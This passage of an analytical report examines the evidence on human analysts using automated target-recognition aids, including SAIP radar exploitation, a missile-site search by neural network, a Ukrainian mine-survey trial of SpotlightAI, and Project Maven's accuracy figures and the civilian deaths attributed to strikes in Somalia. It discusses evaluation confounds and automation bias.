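In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), seven people monitored a simulated drone mission with and without an AI assistant and rated their workload, but those ratings don't measure how many casualties they would have found. *Psych-Occlusion* trained a detector using data on how accurately people found a person in still drone images. This could affect how much the detector's errors overlap with people's, but the experiment did not test people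 searching with the detector's help.

The main experiments with aids for infrared and drone video all date from 2017 or earlier and used simulated aids, mock aids or a motion detector. Most of the evidence on people searching with neural networks therefore comes from still images, including Deza and colleagues' finding that a network reduced false reports. Xu and colleagues did use video and a modern detector, but their annotators marked faces in recordings rather than searching a live feed.

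Experiments with still images cannot measure what an analyst misses on one screen while checking a cue on another. In Carretta and colleagues' simulated city, each feed passed 250 vehicles in five minutes. While an analyst checked one feed for five seconds, about a dozen vehicles would pass on the other three.

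## Trials and records from operational use

Carretta and colleagues knew where every target was in their simulated city and could vary the aid while keeping the task the same. Agencies seldom have that control in the field. They send one team to one place on one day and may never learn what the team missed. If a team with an aid reports more targets than a team without one, the reason could be the aid, the terrain or the people on each team.

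### Separating the aid from the site and the analyst

Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, argued that evaluators must isolate the effect of the aid from everything else that affects how well analysts read images. For example, suppose that without an aid, analyst A finds 80% of the targets at an easy site and analyst B finds 70%. Each finds ten percentage points fewer at a harder site, and the aid adds five points to either analyst's score. If A uses the aid at the easy site and B works without it at the harder one, they score 85% and 60%, and the aid appears to add 25 points instead of five.

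The evaluators can correct this by having both analysts work at both sites and switching who has the aid:

| | Easy site | Harder site |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 85% with the aid | 70% without |
| Analyst B | 70% without | 65% with the aid |

The scores now average 75% with the aid and 70% without it, which gives the correct difference of five points. Real analysts and sites don't differ by such neat amounts, so a trial needs many of each. Habits can also carry over from one condition to the next, as they did for the face annotators who worked more slowly after using the restrained aid.

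In a demonstration called Aided Target Acquisition Perception Testing, Eckstein and Irvine tried out procedures for testing people with and without an aid. They aimed to validate the method, measures and software for later evaluations.

The US military had used an aid at field exercises by then. In the 1990s its research agency, DARPA, funded Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP), a system that searched aerial radar images for vehicles. (IMINT is short for imagery intelligence.) *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) explains that a detector first marked bright objects. Later steps scored each object, discarded those with low scores and tried to match the rest to a library of known vehicles. The designers wanted a report within five minutes because missile launchers move, and they planned for an analyst to spend about two minutes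 on each scene.

Judging by the design figures, analysts may have had very little time to check each cue. The detector averaged 170 false alarms per square kilometre, and later steps were meant to cut these by a factor of up to 100. The radar covered about 138 square kilometres a minute, roughly one scene. Even with the full reduction, a scene would have contained about 235 false cues, leaving about half a second for each. But SAIP also ranked its cues and grouped them into likely military units, so analysts may not have needed to check them one by one.

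In March and April 1997, analysts used SAIP during exercises in California and New Mexico. In 23.75 hours of test flights it handled 1,529 batches of images. Sisterson and colleagues report that the system was reliable and that the analysts "seemed pleased" with it, but they give no hit rate or count of false reports.

SAIP saved some of the data needed for such a count. When an analyst moved to the next image, the software stored any cues the analyst had changed, added or deleted. At an exercise, the organisers can also record where the vehicles are. Evaluators could have compared the two records to count the false cues analysts accepted and the unmarked vehicles they missed.

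### Missile sites in southeastern China

In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri published a test of a neural network that searched satellite imagery of about 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile launch sites. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. The researchers knew of 14 sites in the area, and people found two more during the test.

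Three students with 500 to 900 hours of experience with satellite images searched the whole area by eye. They took 60 hours on average and found between 12 and 15 of the 16 sites. Six other people looked only at places the network had picked out, and accepted or rejected each one. Four were novices, who took an average of 42 minutes and found 86% of the sites. On F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, the novices scored 89.9% and the students 90.0%. The other two, who had long experience with imagery, each found 15 sites and made no false reports.

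The computers needed up to 14 hours for each of the ten parts of the area to prepare the images and run the network. The novices then spent 42 minutes reviewing the network's candidates. This cut human labour by a factor of about eighty, after the researchers allowed for some land that the network had not processed. SpaceNews reported that the computer had matched the accuracy of human analysts, but mistakenly gave the 42 minutes as the computer's search time.

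The novices' success is more surprising given how often the network was wrong. Its candidates covered 0.15% of the area, or roughly 2,000 places, and fewer than 1% were real sites, compared with 15% of the cues in the example with 1,000 tiles. The novices spent a little over a second on each candidate. Their published scores imply that together they accepted only three of nearly 8,000 false candidates, whereas the trained radar analysts in Setter and colleagues' experiment accepted about 40% of false cues.

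The likely explanation is that a ring of launch pads is large and distinctive in an ordinary photograph, while a troop carrier on radar can look like a bulldozer. The search shows that people can cope with a very high proportion of false cues from a working neural network if they can reject each one at a glance, but it doesn't show how they would treat false cues that look like the target. Curt Davis, who directs the Missouri centre that did the work, told SpaceNews that North Korea's mobile launchers are a harder problem.

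The test also gave the reviewers no chance to find unmarked targets, so the share of unmarked images searched (s in the formula for the joint hit rate) was zero by design. The network had given one real site a confidence of 99.999%, but a later program discarded it because no neighbouring patch had also scored highly. All six reviewers missed that site because it never appeared on their screens. The novices accepted about 92% of the real sites they saw, and their hit rate was lower than that only because it counted the discarded site as a miss.

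Different people worked with and without the aid, which weakens the comparison in the way Eckstein and Irvine had warned about. The novices who used the aid had less experience than the students who worked without it, so this difference probably counted against the aid. But the novices also had a screen built for rapid review, and nobody used a similar screen without the network. With only 16 sites, a single miss changes a person's hit rate by about six percentage points.

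### Two mine survey teams in Ukraine

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, ran a trial during its operations. Its survey teams in Ukraine look for evidence of mines and other explosives and draw the boundaries of hazardous areas, which other teams later clear. Staff used to examine drone images of the ground frame by frame. They can now upload the images to SpotlightAI, a detector that draws red boxes around suspected items. A person then marks each item as confirmed, suspect or removed.

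From 1 August to 8 September 2025, one team worked without SpotlightAI and another worked with it. Both worked in the same region, at sites assigned at random. Htut, in *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, gives these results:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Sites covered | 11 | 4 |
| Total area of the sites | 1,090,000 m² | 800,400 m² |
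| Hazardous areas confirmed | 2 | 2 |
| Total size of the hazardous areas | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |
| Hazardous area per person-hour | 57.66 m² | 119.85 m² |
| "Accuracy" | 1.71% | 4.88% |
| Explosive items found on disposal call-outs | 23 in 13 call-outs | 31 in 4 call-outs |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours analysing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Person-hours on "other activities" | 123.5 | 78 |

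Htut concludes that the detector did not make the survey faster but seems to have made it more efficient and more accurate. Htut bases the efficiency claim on the hazardous area confirmed per person-hour, which was 2.08 times as large for the team with the detector.

That ratio depends on four hazardous areas, two for each team. The teams never surveyed the same site, and the sites given to the team with the detector were about twice as large on average. If one of those sites contained a large minefield, that team would have scored well with or without the software. Random assignment evens out such differences over many sites, but 15 sites and two teams are too few.

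The teams also spent their time differently. Excluding the hours for "other activities", which Htut does not describe, the team without the detector worked 200 hours and the team with it worked 248, which lowers the ratio from 2.08 to about 1.7. Some of the excluded hours may have been necessary to the survey, so 1.7 is not a corrected result, but the change shows how much the ratio depends on which hours are counted.

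Htut measures accuracy as the share of the assigned land that a team confirmed as hazardous. A team sent to heavily mined villages will therefore appear more accurate than one sent to clean fields, even if both find every mine. A team that draws its boundaries too wide will also score higher, yet Htut explains elsewhere that good evidence lets surveyors draw tighter boundaries, which spares clearance teams months of work on safe ground.

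The number of items per call-out has a similar problem. The team with the detector averaged 7.75 items over four call-outs and the other team averaged 1.77, but ordnance often lies in clusters, and an average from four call-outs can depend on a single cluster. The totals were much closer, with 31 items for the team with the detector and 23 for the other.

The hours spent on images are better evidence that the detector helped. The team with the detector flew its drones for twice as long but spent almost the same time analysing the images. If flying time is a fair guide to the number of images, the team analysed them about twice as fast. The table does not show whether the team searched each image more quickly with the help of the boxes or skipped images that had none. Skipping images would leave in place any mines the detector had missed in them.

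Htut did not measure how many mines the detector left unmarked or how many false cues the team rejected. The organisation may already hold some of this information, because users mark the items they remove. Clearance teams later search the hazardous areas thoroughly, so their finds could reveal mines that the survey missed there, but not mines in fields that the survey had declared safe.

The organisation's older records look even more favourable. Over about a year from March 2024, it used SpotlightAI on 13.4% of its survey sites, which accounted for 76.4% of the hazardous area it identified. But teams have more reason to fly drones and process images where they already expect to find explosives. Htut warns that the records may also count an area twice if a clearance team ran the software on it again. In September 2024, the area attributed to SpotlightAI exceeded the total for all surveys.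 Htut acknowledges that neither the trial nor the records establish cause and effect, and calls for larger samples.

### How accurate Project Maven has been

Far more people use Maven, but the published evidence about it is thinner. According to Bloomberg figures repeated by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the first algorithm, which went to the Middle East in December 2017, was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, mentions models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle.

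None of these reports defines accuracy. A figure of 60% could mean that the software found 60% of the tanks, that 60% of the boxes it drew were on tanks, or that it named 60% of the vehicles correctly. The figures are also for software from 2024 or earlier. Two of the three reports describe a sharp fall in performance when the scene changed, as Ratches warned could happen.

The published figures also don't include a score for soldiers working with the software. Suppose that the 84% for soldiers alone and the 60% for the software are hit rates, and that soldiers accept 98% of correct cues. If they search for unmarked tanks as well as they would without the aid, the joint hit rate is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.84, or about 92%. If the aid makes them miss a third of the unmarked tanks they would otherwise have found, the joint rate falls to about 81%, slightly worse than soldiers alone. The published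 figures therefore don't show whether the aid helps or harms soldiers' performance.

In snow, the second assumption gives a joint rate of about 69%, even if the snow does not affect the soldiers' own search. Soldiers might protect themselves by noticing when the software gets worse. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), soldiers from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps recalled noticing an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted, and working with its developers to improve it. This is good evidence that users can detect a broad decline. It does not show how often they notice a single error, and the soldiers could not have recalled a decline that nobody noticed.

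Probasco's main measure of success is efficiency. In exercises, about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Manson has studied the programme closely and the warning is serious, but speed alone does not show that checking has failed. The novices in the missile-site search spent about a second on each candidate and rejected nearly every false one. Seventy-two seconds could be enough to recognise a ring of launch pads but far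 too little to identify who is in a car.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

A strike in Syria in 2019 shows the difference between detecting a vehicle and knowing who is in it. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

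The cue was correct and made up for a human miss if the detector was meant to find vehicles, but by Barakat's account it was false if the detector was meant to find enemy vehicles. No public information shows what the commander thought the detection meant, or whether the commander would have ordered the attack if a person had spotted the vehicle. The case therefore cannot establish automation bias, although it shows that people's interpretation of a detection box can matter a great deal.

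Shabibi's article, a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, also examines strikes in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version published by Airwars, reports that Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. The counts below are Airwars figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from them.

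| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but with so few strikes this change could easily be due to chance.

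Maven may have increased the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets, but several other changes at about the same time could also have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

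The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers can't compare strikes with and without it. The Intercept says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and also that the role of AI is nearly impossible to establish. The counts are consistent with both statements. They are a reason to doubt claims that Maven made targeting safer, but they are little help in judging whether analysts trusted its boxes too much.

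### Looking for automation bias in a log

An agency's own logs could be more informative than public records, but only if someone also establishes what was in the images. Suppose a log records 1,000 cues and 800 acceptances, and 800 of the cues were correct. The log would show the same totals whether analysts judged every cue correctly or accepted four out of five at random. In the random case, they would have reported about 160 false targets and rejected about 160 real ones.

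OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in which software picked out an old tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed it before a message went to a rocket launcher. The confirmation shows that people made the decision. The organisers would also need to record what soldiers did when the software picked out something that was not a target to find out whether they would have caught an error.

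Unmarked targets are harder to study, because a log has no entry for a target that neither the software nor the analyst noticed. Someone has to search the unmarked images again without knowing the earlier result. In the example with 1,000 tiles, only one of the 941 tiles without a cue held a target. At that rate, a second analyst would have to search about 9,400 tiles to come across ten such targets. The search would take about 13 hours at five seconds per tile, and the second analyst would probably miss some of the targets too. It would also show only how many targets the first analysts had missed. To find out how many they missed because of the aid, the agency would have to give the same tiles to comparable analysts who had never seen the aid's output.
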